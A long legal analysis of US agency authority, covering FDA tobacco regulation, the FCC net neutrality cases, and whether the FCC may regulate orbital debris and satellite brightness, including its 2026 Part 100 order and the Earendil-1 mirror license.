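In 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes, explicitly gave the FDA authority over tobacco products. The law addressed the mismatch the Court had identified by putting tobacco in a separate chapter with its own test. Under that test, the FDA asks whether a rule is appropriate for protecting public health and does not have to find the product safe. The law forbade the agency to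 ban cigarettes outright or require that they contain no nicotine, and it told the FDA to reissue most of the 1996 rules. Congress also let the FDA extend the law to other tobacco products by regulation, so the agency could cover new products without stretching its statute, as it did with electronic cigarettes in 2016.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic, or charge websites for faster delivery. Whether the FCC may require it depends on two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A telecommunications service carries the user's own information, unchanged, for a fee, and the FCC can regulate its provider closely as a common carrier. An information service lets users acquire, store, process or retrieve information by means of telecommunications, and the FCC may not treat its provider as a common carrier.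 Broadband internet access somewhat resembles both, and the FCC repeatedly changed its mind about which it was.

| FCC action | Classification of broadband | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 ruling on cable broadband | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it, 2005 |
| 2008 order against Comcast | Information service | D.C. Circuit struck it down, 2010 |
| 2010 net neutrality rules | Information service | D.C. Circuit struck down most of them, 2014 |
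| 2015 net neutrality rules | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld them, 2016 |
| 2017 repeal | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld most of it, 2019 |
| 2024 net neutrality rules | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck them down, January 2025 |

The first net neutrality dispute began when Comcast interfered with customers' file sharing through BitTorrent. The FCC ruled against the company, relying on its ancillary authority. Comcast conceded that its service was communication by wire, so the court had to decide whether the order served a duty set by statute. The FCC mainly cited congressional statements of policy, such as the goal of preserving a vibrant and competitive internet. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that a statement of policy is not a duty, reasoning that if it were, the FCC could regulate almost anything.

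For its 2010 rules, the Commission relied on section 706 of the 1996 law, which instructs it to encourage the spread of broadband. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the court accepted section 706 as a source of authority. It upheld the requirement that providers disclose how they manage traffic, but struck down the bans on blocking and unreasonable discrimination because those bans treated providers as common carriers even though the FCC had classified them otherwise. The FCC's cable access rules had failed for a similar reason in 1979.

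In 2015 the FCC removed that conflict by reclassifying broadband as a telecommunications service. A divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the rules the next year under *Chevron*, because it found the definitions ambiguous and the agency's reading reasonable. When the full court declined to rehear the case in 2017, Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, argued in dissent that a rule of such economic importance needed clear authorization from Congress. The FCC's new leadership then restored the earlier classification, and the D.C. Circuit deferred to that reading too.

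The court's 2019 decision went against the FCC on one point, setting aside its ban on states passing their own net neutrality laws. The court reasoned that an agency that says it has no power to regulate a service generally can't displace state regulation of it either. This allowed California's 2018 law to take effect.

In 2024 the FCC again classified broadband as a telecommunications service. *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes before the Sixth Circuit decided whether the FCC's rules were lawful, so the court had to choose the better reading itself. The FCC argued that providers mostly transmit data and that websites supply the information. The court answered that an information service need only offer a "capability" to retrieve information, which is what customers buy from an internet provider. It held that broadband is an information service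 and that the 2024 rules were unlawful. The court had cited the major questions doctrine when it put the rules on hold in August 2024, but it based its final decision on the statutory definitions.

The ruling was the first large test of the FCC's powers after *Loper Bright*. Under *Chevron*, a court could uphold either reading of the statute, so each new majority on the Commission could reverse the last. Now a court's ruling on what the statute means binds later commissions, at least within that circuit. The groups that favored the rules decided in 2025 not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Congress never settled the matter. The Senate voted in 2018 to undo the repeal and the House passed a net neutrality bill in 2019, but each measure died in the other chamber.

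### A narrower public interest

The net neutrality cases were about definitions and did not settle how far the FCC's public-interest standard reaches. The Fifth Circuit took up that question in *National Religious Broadcasters v. FCC* in May 2025. The FCC had revived a form in 2024 that it had not collected since 2001. Broadcast stations used the form to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their employees, and the FCC planned to publish each station's answers. It argued that the data would serve the public interest and that Congress had approved the practice in a 1992 law.

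The court vacated the order. It accepted that the public-interest standard is broad, but held that the FCC may use it only in connection with a power that Congress granted elsewhere in the Act, not to pursue the general welfare. The judges found no provision that authorized the FCC to collect and publish this kind of employment data.

This is much narrower than the Supreme Court's view in 1943, when it upheld the FCC's rules on network contracts as part of a comprehensive mandate. The two views can be reconciled, since the contracts governed what stations put on the air and the form did not. But a company that objects to a license condition can now ask the FCC to name the provision that authorizes it. The decision binds lower courts in only three states, and it concerned a politically charged subject and left constitutional objections undecided. It may still have wider influence because the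 FCC, which lost the case, now cites it as a limit on its own powers.

### Why some mandates held

An agency was most likely to lose when its rules conflicted with a statute. The cable access rules and the 2010 net neutrality rules both conflicted with limits on common carriage, and the tobacco rules conflicted with a safety test that would have forced a ban. In each case the agency lost despite having a sensible goal and some statutory language to support it. The conflicting provision did not have to name the regulated industry, since the one that defeated the cable access rules protected broadcasters. The FCC won in 2016 after it reclassified broadband to avoid the conflict, but that victory lasted only as long as courts deferred to the classification.

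No law forbade the FCC to protect BitTorrent users or to collect employment data, but it lost both cases because it could not connect its action to a specific duty. For its cable rules in 1968, it could point to section 307(b) and to the stations that cable might harm. How closely a rule is tied to a duty depends partly on how many predictions lie between the rule and the result, and by that measure the FCC's case on cable was only somewhat better than its case on the broadcast flag. The larger difference was that cable companies were engaged in communication by wire when the rule applied to them.

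The effect of economic scale is harder to judge. Scale counted heavily against the FDA and probably made the Sixth Circuit more willing to suspend the 2024 rules. Yet the FCC won in 1968 against an industry whose growth it called explosive, and in 2016 against a far larger one. Scale seems to matter mainly when the agency's authority is already doubtful, because it leads judges to ask for clearer statutory language. Judges do this more often now than in 1968, so an agency with a small, technical rule has an advantage over one that proposes to remake an industry.

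*Southwestern Cable* predates *Chevron* by 16 years and does not depend on deference, so the FCC can still rely on it. But its assumption that Congress's broad language in 1934 was a reason to let the Commission regulate new technologies as they developed is dated. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits instead looked for a provision that covered the specific action the FCC wanted to take.

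## Whether the FCC has legal authority over orbital debris

The Communications Act does not mention orbital debris, so the FCC has based its debris rules on provisions about radio. It explained its reasoning in 2004 and has added little since. One argument relies on section 303(g), which requires the Commission to encourage better use of radio. Another relies on the public-interest standard for granting licenses, and a third on the FCC's ancillary authority to protect communications equipment in space. Members of Congress from both parties have disputed the FCC's authority since 2020, and in July 2026 the Commission conceded part of their case.

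### Section 303(g)

Jessica Rosenworcel, then FCC chair, singled out section 303(g), on the "larger and more effective use of radio", when she defended the five-year disposal rule in letters to House members (FCC 2022). A satellite destroyed by debris provides no radio service, so rules that keep orbits usable arguably make radio more effective.

The Supreme Court has read Section 303(g), which tells the FCC to encourage the use of radio, broadly. When it upheld the FCC's network rules in 1943, it rejected the view that the Commission may deal only with technical and engineering obstacles to the use of radio. Orbital debris is a more physical obstacle than the contracts between networks and local stations that those rules covered. But "encourage" is a weak basis for a deadline backed by fines. Cheaper rockets would also encourage the use of radio from space, and nobody thinks the FCC may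 regulate launch prices. Section 303(g) is harder to dismiss than the policy statements the FCC relied on unsuccessfully in the Comcast case, because it is among the things the Commission "shall" do, but its wording is almost as general.

Section 303(d) of the Communications Act directs the FCC to determine the location of stations, and an orbit is the nearest thing a satellite has to a location. A court might accept that this covers where a satellite may fly and for how long. It might also decide that a dead satellite is not a station because it no longer transmits. The FCC did not cite section 303(d) as a basis for regulating debris when it set out its authority in 2026.

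### The public-interest standard

The FCC concluded in 2004, and again in 2020, that debris is relevant to whether a license would serve the public interest. In her 2022 letters, Rosenworcel added that operators control their spacecraft by radio, which creates a "direct connection" between the radio links the FCC licenses and the physical operation of the satellite.

The FCC's licensing power does bear on satellites, since a commercial satellite is of little use without a radio license. But operators also control drones and some cranes by radio, and by the same reasoning the FCC could write safety rules for those. The best precedent for the FCC is probably the appeals court decision that let it refuse a license for a radio tower that would endanger aircraft. The tower, like a satellite, was a radio station that put others at physical risk. However, section 303(q) of the Communications Act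 deals expressly with towers, so the precedent may not extend to satellites.

The Fifth Circuit's 2025 ruling on employment data made this argument much harder to use without another provision to support it.

### Ancillary authority, tested on two rules

The FCC's ancillary theory is that debris rules protect communications facilities in space, and that protecting them is part of managing spectrum.

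The first part of the ancillary test requires the subject to be communication by wire or radio. The broadcast flag failed this part because it applied after the transmission was over, which may also be true of a disposal deadline. But the FCC has a good response, which is that satellite operators are its own licensees, unlike the manufacturers it tried to regulate with the flag. Operators also have to plan for disposal before launch and usually carry it out by radio command.

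The second part requires a link to a specific duty, and whether a debris rule has one depends on whom it protects. If an operator abandons the 200-kilogram satellite from the earlier examples at 600 kilometers, it drifts for about 12 years and has a 1-in-4,200 chance of hitting a large object. If the operator first lowers it enough to come down within five years, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, assuming the same yearly risk. For 1,000 such satellites, the expected number of collisions drops from 0.24 to 0.1. Each collision could destroy a working satellite or scatter fragments that later destroy one, and every working satellite carries radio equipment. The rule is therefore only a few steps removed from protecting a radio service, and engineers can estimate the probability of each step.

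Under the limit on casualties on the ground, the satellite passes with two fuel tanks that survive reentry, at a risk of about 1 in 26,000. With eight such tanks, the risk rises to about 1 in 6,500 and the satellite fails, so the operator would have to redesign it or steer it into an empty stretch of ocean. Either change would make people safer but would protect no radio service, because the satellite's mission is over and its tanks pose no threat to other satellites once they have fallen out of orbit.

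The FCC could reply that because its disposal deadline brings satellites down, it must make sure the deadline doesn't just move the danger from orbit to the ground. That argument has some force for a satellite at 800 kilometers, which would otherwise stay up for nearly two centuries, but much less for the satellite at 600 kilometers, which will come down anyway with about the same risk to people below. The casualty limit also fills less of a gap, because the FAA reviews payloads for public safety before launch.

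The same reasoning limits how the FCC can justify its other rules. Rosenworcel told the House members that collisions endanger astronauts, other spacecraft and the environment. Under the ancillary theory, the FCC can rely only on the danger to other spacecraft, and only because they carry radios.

### The critics' case

The House committee responsible for space policy has objected to the FCC's debris rules under three FCC chairs. Its leaders from both parties wrote to Ajit Pai in April 2020 and to Rosenworcel two days before the five-year vote in September 2022. They said the Commission lacked clear authority from Congress and that acting without it would cause confusion, or at worst harm American competitiveness in space. They also said the FCC's own notice had raised doubts about its legal basis. That reading is a little unfair, since the notice only asked whether the 2004 order had cited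 every relevant source of authority, and agencies often put such questions to the public.

The leaders of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) made their fullest case against the FCC's authority in February 2026, when they asked chairman Brendan Carr to withdraw the Part 100 proposal or confine it to radio licensing. They objected in particular to the duty to "take all possible steps" against collisions and to a requirement that applicants certify compliance with a limit on human casualties. They argued that Congress regulates private space activity explicitly when it wants to, as it did for launches in 1984 and remote sensing in 1992, and has never given the FCC similar powers. The remote-sensing law is especially strong support for this argument because it expressly covers how licensees dispose of their satellites.

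The committee leaders also cited *Loper Bright*, under which the FCC can no longer count on courts to defer to its reading of the law. They argued that the FCC needs clear authorization from Congress under *West Virginia v. EPA* because its rules would affect billions of dollars of commercial activity and the country's obligations under the Outer Space Treaty.

The argument from *Loper Bright* is more persuasive than the one from the major questions doctrine, which fits poorly because the FCC has reviewed debris plans since 2004 and its five-year limit was close to what many operators already did. A court would be more likely to apply the doctrine if the FCC used the same authority to cap the size of constellations or decide which companies may use which orbits.

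TechFreedom, a technology policy group in Washington, filed objections before and after *Loper Bright*. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, filed the day before the June 2024 decision, Dunstan (2024) called the public-interest standard a "wafer-thin reed" for debris rules, borrowing the phrase from a 2021 Supreme Court ruling against a federal ban on evictions. He compared the rules to the broadcast flag and argued that a gap in regulation does not entitle an agency to fill it. He also criticized the FCC for attaching debris conditions to individual licenses, saying that these conditions multiply over time and differ between companies.

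After *Loper Bright*, TechFreedom (2024) argued that the FCC could receive at most *Skidmore* deference, an older and weaker standard under which a judge gives an agency's view as much weight as its thoroughness, consistency and expertise deserve. TechFreedom contended that NASA is the government's expert on debris and that FCC commissioners had admitted this. Carr, then a commissioner, had welcomed changes that brought the 2020 rules closer to the positions of expert agencies such as NASA. A White House plan from July 2022 put NASA in charge of work on disposal guidelines and gave the FCC a supporting role. Two months later, the FCC adopted a limit that NASA's analysis did not support.

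The FCC does better on consistency, because it has given much the same explanation of its authority for two decades, under chairs from both parties. TechFreedom's filing also dealt only briefly with the exception in *Loper Bright* for delegated discretion, which the FCC could have invoked for the public-interest standard.

TechFreedom accepted that the FCC may require reasonable reports from its licensees. The statute gives some support for treating reports differently from mandates, because section 308(b) expressly lets the FCC demand information from applicants. The 2004 disclosure rules are therefore easier to defend than the mandatory deadline of 2022.

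### The FCC's replies

Rosenworcel's 2022 letters relied heavily on history. The FCC had publicly raised the 25-year guideline as an issue in 2018 and 2020, and no commenter in that proceeding had questioned the agency's statutory authority. In August 2022 she briefed NASA, the Commerce Department and two White House offices. She wrote that no federal agency had objected since 2018. The Commission also had applications pending for more than 64,000 satellites, so waiting for another regulator had drawbacks.

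Judges give more weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after the law passed and has kept ever since, but the FCC adopted its interpretation on debris 70 years after the Communications Act. Congress has never passed a law that assumes the FCC controls debris, though it hasn't passed any that assume the FCC lacks that authority either. This is an important difference from tobacco, where six laws that assumed the FDA lacked authority helped defeat the agency in court.

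The silence of other agencies is weaker evidence of the FCC's authority, since NASA and the Commerce Department can't give the FCC a power that Congress withheld. But it helps answer the complaint that the FCC acted outside the government's normal coordination. Dunstan cited a 2019 Commerce Department filing as a warning of overreach, but in the passage he quoted, the department called for agencies to work together and did not deny the FCC's authority.

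The lack of any other regulator is a good practical reason for the rules, but it does little to establish the FCC's legal authority to make them. The FCC won its 1968 cable case because its rules passed the ancillary test, not because Congress had failed to act.

### What the FCC conceded in July 2026

The FCC published its draft Part 100 order on July 1, 2026. On July 21, the day before the vote, Babin and Lofgren (2026), the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, asked the FCC to postpone it. They called it "unacceptable" that the FCC had not answered their February letter or contacted them at all, and warned that they would consider legislation and oversight.

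The FCC adopted the order on schedule, but the final text includes a new account of the agency's powers. In paragraph 147, the FCC stated that the public-interest standard is "not a separate grant of statutory authority" and that the agency must tie its use of the standard to provisions of the Act. For support, it cited three cases it had lost: the 1979 decision on cable access, the broadcast flag ruling and the Fifth Circuit's 2025 decision.

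Paragraph 148 limits the public-interest review of satellite applications to a few categories:

| Category of review | Legal basis that the FCC gave |
|---|---|
| Harmful interference | Express authority over spectrum |
| Spectrum efficiency | Express authority over spectrum |
| Foreign ownership, including foreign licensing | Express authority in section 310 |
| Orbital debris | Ancillary to spectrum management, citing the 2004 order and section 303(g) |

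Debris is the only category without an express legal basis. The original proposal called it "space safety", and the Commission said it changed the name "in the interest of precision". The new name is narrower, since "space safety" could include the safety of astronauts or people on the ground.

After this concession, the public-interest standard supports debris rules only if the FCC can point to another provision. The FCC points to section 303(g), through its 2004 order. Courts generally judge a rule on the reasons the agency gave when adopting it. If someone challenges the debris rules in Part 100, the FCC will probably have to defend them as ancillary to spectrum management and will find it hard to switch to an argument it left out, such as one based on section 303(d).

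The Commission removed the phrase "enhance space safety" from its list of powers but did not narrow the rules to match. It kept the duty to take all possible steps after a collision warning, which the House letter had singled out. It also turned several disclosures into direct obligations, going beyond the information-gathering that even TechFreedom accepts. Elsewhere in the order, it defended the requirement that satellites be trackable by saying it would "enhance space safety". A challenger could fairly question how that finding relates to radio.

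Under Part 100, FCC staff may ask applicants for information only if they tie each request to a specific rule or legal requirement. The FCC will forward another federal agency's request for information only when it concerns a matter within the FCC's own jurisdiction.

On July 31, nine days after the vote, Carr replied to Babin and Lofgren. He said that the FCC had revised the order because of their February letter and described the new limits as "a marked change from the original draft". He wrote that the FCC's review rested on authority "provided expressly in the Communications Act", but for debris he relied instead on the ancillary argument. He did not discuss *Loper Bright*, the major questions doctrine or the limit on casualties. A separate statement on the order from the FCC (2026) went further than the order by listing debris among the agency's "core statutory responsibilities".

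### Why no court has decided the question

As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether the FCC may regulate debris, and no lawsuit over the debris rules in Part 100 had drawn public attention. The critics who are surest that the FCC lacks authority would have trouble suing. TechFreedom operates no satellites, so it has no concrete injury. Members of Congress generally cannot sue an agency for taking over a decision they think belongs to Congress.

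Satellite companies have standing to sue, but few have a good reason to. Many already fly low enough to meet the five-year limit, and all of them depend on the FCC for future licenses. The companies that objected to the 2020 rules wanted clearer guidance more than they wanted the FCC to stop regulating debris. *FCC Doubles Down on Case by Case Approach to Orbital Debris Mitigation*, a law firm's alert, reported that the Space Bureau planned to provide more guidance on what applicants must disclose.

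Rivals sue over satellite licenses, but they usually want more regulation of a competitor. In a 2024 case over SpaceX's license for its newer Starlink satellites, DISH argued that the FCC had not adequately considered interference, and an astronomy group argued that it had skipped an environmental review. The D.C. Circuit upheld the license in an opinion by Judge Rao (2024). TechFreedom supported the FCC.

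A company that the FCC has fined or refused a license over debris is the most likely to challenge its authority in court. For example, a start-up that wants to fly small satellites without thrusters at 600 kilometers would have to add propulsion or choose a lower orbit. It would have a clear legal injury and fewer other FCC applications at risk than DISH had in 2023, but it might not have the money for a long case.

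Deadlines further limit legal challenges. A party challenging an FCC rule directly must go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the rule's publication in the Federal Register. Appeals of licensing decisions are due within 30 days. The time for direct challenges to the 2004, 2020 and 2022 debris rules has therefore passed. A company can usually still argue that a rule exceeds the statute when the FCC applies it to that company, but it must first risk a penalty or a refusal. An applicant that dislikes the conditions on its license has 30 days to reject the grant. Otherwise, FCC rules treat it as having accepted the conditions.

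Challengers also have to give the Commission a chance to consider their argument before they take it to court. That would have been an obstacle for the companies in the 2018 proceeding, since nobody there raised the FCC's authority. It is less of an obstacle now that the Commission has addressed the subject in the Part 100 order.

Staff decisions also delay court review. The Space Bureau handles most satellite applications, and a party must ask the full Commission to review a bureau's decision before going to court. The Commission can take a long time to respond. Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case* describes an advocacy group that asked judges to force the Commission to review a staff order on a television license.

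### The Commerce Department's alternative

The House committee leaders would prefer the Commerce Department to oversee activity in orbit. President Trump made it the lead civilian agency for space traffic management in a 2018 directive. In August 2025, he told the department in Executive Order 14335 to propose a process, known as mission authorization, for approving "novel" missions that existing rules do not clearly cover.

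In March 2026, the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* set out a voluntary Space Commerce Certification. A company would submit one free application for each mission. The office would send it to other agencies, including the FCC, and grant the certificate within 120 days if nobody raised a concern about national security, foreign policy, treaty obligations or safety. The FCC could waive its debris rules for that mission and instead require the licensee to obtain and comply with a certificate.

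Communications and remote-sensing satellites are not eligible, because the office considers them already clearly regulated. The FCC's debris rules would therefore still apply to the great majority of commercial satellites. The office's examples of novel activities include satellite servicing, work on the Moon, and orbital data centers like the system the FCC licensed for SpaceX in November 2026.

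The Commerce proposal still raises the question of whether the FCC has authority over debris. Because the certificate is voluntary, the office could not fine a company that broke its promises. It would depend on the FCC and the FAA to penalize the company through their licenses. The proposal allows for FCC enforcement only where a commitment serves the FCC's own statutory interests. If the FCC has no power over debris, it's hard to see how it could penalize a licensee for breaking a debris promise made to Commerce.

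Commerce's authority is also thin. The proposal cites laws that tell the office to foster the space industry's growth and seek the removal of obstacles to it. That language is as general as section 303(g), though it may be enough for a voluntary program. Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch* also objected that the process appears to circumvent the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to seek public comment before making rules. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warned that the certificate may increase uncertainty for companies. Part 100 leaves room for the plan by letting the FCC accept another expert agency's review of part of an application.

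The program is at an early stage. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*, the office chose four companies for a pilot in November 2026 and released a draft application form for public comment. The FCC and FAA keep their statutory duties, and applicants may still need separate permission from each.

Congress could settle the matter by assigning the job to an agency, but it has repeatedly failed to do so. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) traces the attempts back to a 2015 law that required the Obama administration to propose a plan. The administration chose the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, but Republicans in Congress disagreed. A bill giving the role to Commerce nearly passed in 2018 but failed for unrelated reasons. In 2023, the Biden administration sent Congress its own proposal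 just as the House science committee prepared to take up a very different bill, and both stalled.

These failures are weak evidence of what the Communications Act means, since in 1968 the Supreme Court gave almost no weight to failed cable bills, but they do explain why the FCC is still in charge. At a July 2026 hearing on the Commerce plan, Babin would not say whether the plan was enough or whether Congress needed to legislate. Lofgren said that Congress had seen many proposals over the years and had "not yet landed on a solution".

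## Satellite brightness: from license conditions to the space mirror the FCC said it could not judge

The FCC argues that it can regulate debris because collisions destroy radio equipment. Sunlight reflected off a satellite doesn't damage radio equipment, but for several years the FCC included conditions on brightness in satellite licenses, and companies accepted them. In July 2026 its Space Bureau ruled on a satellite built to reflect as much sunlight as possible, and concluded that it had no authority over the reflected light.

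### Why bright satellites matter to astronomers

A satellite in low orbit stays in sunlight for some time after night falls on the ground below, so people see it most easily after dusk and before dawn. If it crosses a telescope's view during a long exposure, it leaves a streak on the image, and a bright satellite can saturate the detector. This especially affects searches for asteroids that might hit the Earth, because astronomers do some of that work in twilight.

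Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. A lower number means a brighter object, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100. In a dark place, people can see stars down to about magnitude 6. The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites be no brighter than magnitude 7, just too faint for the naked eye. Except for that limit, the magnitudes below come from a filing by the American Astronomical Society (2026), the main organization of professional astronomers in the United States. Earendil-1 is the mirror satellite that the Bureau approved in July.

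| Object | Magnitude | Brightness compared with the recommended limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended limit for satellites | 7 | 1 |
| Typical Starlink satellite | about 5 | 6 times |
| International Space Station, on average | −4 | 25,000 times |
| Full moon | −12.6 | 70 million times |
| Earendil-1 at its peak (predicted) | −14.6 | 440 million times |

In a separate filing on SpaceX's orbital data centers, the American Astronomical Society warned that meeting the magnitude 7 target does not guarantee safety when satellites number in the tens or hundreds of thousands. Citing measurements by Mallama and Cole (2025), it added that most of SpaceX's current satellites miss the target. Sathiaseelan (2026), of the Cambridge Judge Business School, counted more than 1.7 million satellites in proposals before the FCC in July 2026.

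### Conditions that asked companies to try

In December 2022, the FCC approved 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, about a quarter of the number SpaceX had requested (FCC, 2022). It listed effects on astronomy among the concerns that "parties deem to be environmental" and dealt with them through license conditions. One condition required SpaceX to work toward an agreement on optical astronomy with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for many of the country's telescopes, and to report its progress every year. The FCC claimed no general power over brightness and set no limit on it.

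The following month, SpaceX and the NSF announced an agreement in which SpaceX committed to "continuing to work to reduce the optical brightness" of its satellites to magnitude 7 or fainter by changing their design or orientation.

The FCC took a similar approach to AST SpaceMobile, a Texas company whose satellites connect directly to ordinary mobile phones. That takes very large antennas, which reflect a lot of light. AST's test satellite, BlueWalker 3, reached magnitude 0.4, as bright as some of the brightest stars. In 2024 the FCC told AST to try in good faith to make its satellites fainter, according to isstracker.pl's *FCC clears AST SpaceMobile constellation as launch setback clouds ramp-up*. In April 2026 the FCC licensed a constellation of 248 AST satellites and reported that the company had a preliminary agreement with the NSF and was still meeting with NASA about light pollution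 (FCC, 2026).

Companies can accept conditions like these with little risk of breaking them. The FCC could penalize a company that refused to talk to the NSF or never filed a required report. It would struggle to penalize one that tried to darken its satellites and failed, because neither SpaceX nor AST promised to reach a particular brightness. By contrast, DISH paid a penalty over EchoStar-7 because the satellite plainly missed the 300-kilometer figure in its disposal plan.

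Individual Starlink satellites became fainter, but much of the improvement came before the FCC imposed its condition. SpaceX began fitting sunshades in 2020, and Mallama found that satellites with them were about 1.3 magnitudes fainter than the original design, or roughly 30 percent as bright. SpaceX later dropped the sunshades because they got in the way of its laser links, and turned to surfaces that direct light away from the Earth. Public criticism from astronomers probably did more than the license, since it started earlier. Meanwhile, the number of Starlink satellites in orbit grew from a few hundred to many thousands.

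In January the FCC (2026) authorized another 7,500 of SpaceX's second-generation satellites. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves 7,500 More Starlink Gen2 Satellites*, the agency still found that SpaceX's coordination with NASA and the NSF and its work on redirecting reflections were enough to answer astronomers' concerns.

### A satellite designed to be bright

Reflect Orbital, a California start-up, wants to sell sunlight after dark to customers such as solar farms and search-and-rescue teams. It hopes to have some 50,000 mirrors in orbit by 2035 (Randolph, 2026, *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*). In July 2025 it asked the FCC to license a single test satellite, Earendil-1. Its application, *Application for Authority to Construct, Launch, and Operate a Non-Geostationary Orbit Satellite* (2025), requested radio frequencies only for commanding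 the satellite and sending data back. The company would steer the mirror by radio, but the mirror itself would transmit nothing.

The mirror measures 18 by 18 meters. The Sun looks about half a degree wide, so even a perfectly flat mirror produces a spreading beam. From 625 kilometers up, the beam lights a patch of ground about 5 kilometers across. The sunlight from the mirror's 324 square meters is spread over nearly 20 million square meters of ground, so each square meter receives at most about 1/60,000 of full daylight. A full moon gives roughly 1/400,000, so the patch could be about six times as bright as moonlight, which matches the astronomers' predicted peak. The real figure would be lower, because the mirror is tilted and absorbs some light. Reflect Orbital told the FCC that the satellite's passing light would be no brighter than moonlight on the ground.

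Even moonlight would be a problem for many telescopes. Astronomers compete for moonless nights because a moonlit sky hides the faintest objects. The atmosphere would also scatter the beam and brighten the sky outside the target area. In June, the American Astronomical Society (2026) gave the FCC simulations of this effect for observers up to 34 kilometers from the beam's center. The simulations used the 54-meter mirror that the company plans for later satellites. The smaller mirror on Earendil-1 would scatter one ninth as much light. The simulations also assumed a cloudless sky, and clouds would scatter more light.

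The society's most serious claim was that the satellite could damage people's eyesight. Reflect Orbital had conceded in a footnote that anyone who looked at it through a telescope wider than 12 inches risked eye damage. Many amateur astronomers use telescopes of about that size, and the society calculated that one as small as 4 inches could be dangerous. It also warned that the beam could briefly blind drivers and pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association complained that the application did not adequately analyze the risk to aircraft.

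Reflect Orbital replied that this was one short test and that it would keep the beam away from observatories. Avoiding observatories would protect professional telescopes better than amateur ones. In a survey by the society, 60 percent of more than 2,000 respondents said they mainly observed from home or from unprotected rural sites.

The society filed a petition to deny the license in March 2026, and 28 scientific organizations submitted joint comments. More than 1,800 people wrote letters, although about two-thirds appeared to follow templates from two campaigns. The Space Review noted that SpaceX's application for a million data-center satellites had drawn nearly 1,500 comments by the time the FCC ruled on Earendil-1.

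### How the Bureau ruled

The Space Bureau approved the satellite on July 9, 2026, in the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026). The license lasts two years instead of the usual 15, to cover about a year of tests and less than a year for the satellite to fall out of orbit.

The Bureau answered the objections to the mirror under the heading "Issues Beyond the Scope of FCC Authority". It reasoned that the Communications Act gives it power over the radio station aboard a spacecraft, but not over everything else the spacecraft does. It also concluded that the public-interest standard could not supply the missing authority, citing *Loper Bright* and three cases the FCC had lost. Two were the cases on cable access and the broadcast flag. The third was *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, a 1986 Supreme Court decision holding that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress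 confers it. Less than two weeks later, the full Commission adopted much the same reading of the standard in Part 100.

The Bureau found that astronomers' objections "fall outside our review", noting that the FCC has no rules to protect optical telescopes. It found the risk of eye injury "too attenuated from the Commission's authority to license communications in the public interest". It also declined to study the mirror's environmental effects, calling them too attenuated from the approval of spectrum use.

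The Bureau also gave a procedural reason, that the Commission should normally impose new obligations on a whole industry by making a rule after public comment, rather than attach them to one company's license. This is a fair principle, and TechFreedom had made a similar complaint about debris conditions. But it is hard to reconcile with the main finding, because if the Communications Act gives the FCC no power over reflected light, a rule would be no more lawful than a license condition. The principle also counts against the conditions that the FCC had imposed on SpaceX and AST, and the Bureau did not try to explain how those conditions fit with its new position.

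The astronomers had relied on those conditions. Reflect Orbital argued that the FCC had never adopted a rule limiting how much light a spacecraft reflects, and the society answered that the agency had repeatedly required operators to reach agreements with the NSF. This time the FCC did not require one, which dismayed the society, according to the American Institute of Physics's science policy news service.

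The Bureau relied on the company's promises instead of imposing a condition. Every grant of this kind requires the licensee to honor the commitments in its application, and Reflect Orbital had committed to coordinate with NASA and the NSF and to work with other astronomers. The International Astronomical Union had asked for more exact terms, including a ban on pointing the beam within 160 kilometers of any listed observatory and a public schedule of where the mirror would point. The Bureau called these requests redundant, but they would have given the FCC terms it could check against what the satellite did, which it can't do with a promise to coordinate. Also, if the FCC fined the company for breaking a promise about light, the company could cite the Bureau's own finding that light is beyond the agency's authority.

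The Bureau also ruled in the alternative, explaining why it would have reached the same result if it did have authority. It considered the chance of eye injury extremely small, because someone would have to look straight at the satellite through a large telescope for long enough while the mirror faced them. It thought the benefits of testing the technology outweighed that risk. It treated many other objections, including some about glare, as complaints about a future constellation, and refused to consider satellites for which the company hadn't applied. The society, however, had raised flash blindness as a danger from the single satellite.

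In a lawsuit, a court that judged these alternative findings reasonable could uphold the license without deciding whether the FCC has power over reflected light.

The Bureau was less strict about the limits of its authority when it counted benefits. It found that the license served the public interest partly because Earendil-1 might be "groundbreaking technology" and would support American leadership in space. Those are benefits of the mirror, since the satellite's radio links are ordinary. The Bureau could answer that section 7 of the Communications Act makes it national policy to encourage new technologies, while no section mentions reflected light. But section 7 is a statement of policy, and the D.C. Circuit held in the Comcast case that such statements do not create duties. The astronomers had made a similar objection in March, arguing that the company could not take credit for the benefits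 of a large constellation while asking the FCC to ignore its harms.

### Why debris counts and light does not

The Communications Act mentions neither orbital debris nor reflected light. The Bureau nevertheless reviewed Earendil-1's debris plan in detail, examining how well the thin mirror would withstand small impacts and how soon the satellite would come down. The company had shown that Earendil-1 would fall out of orbit within a year of the end of its mission, even without using its thrusters.

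DarkSky International, a group that campaigns against light pollution, warned that if the company lost control of the satellite as it came down, the tumbling mirror could send random flashes to the ground for up to a year. The Bureau thought this unlikely and added that flashes were not relevant to its review of a debris plan, so it was willing to consider the risk of the mirror hitting another satellite but not the light it reflected.

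To explain the difference, the Bureau returned to the FCC's 2004 reasoning that limiting debris promotes the wider use of radio. This is a coherent account of the FCC's ancillary authority, because a rule about brightness would not protect any radio station in orbit.

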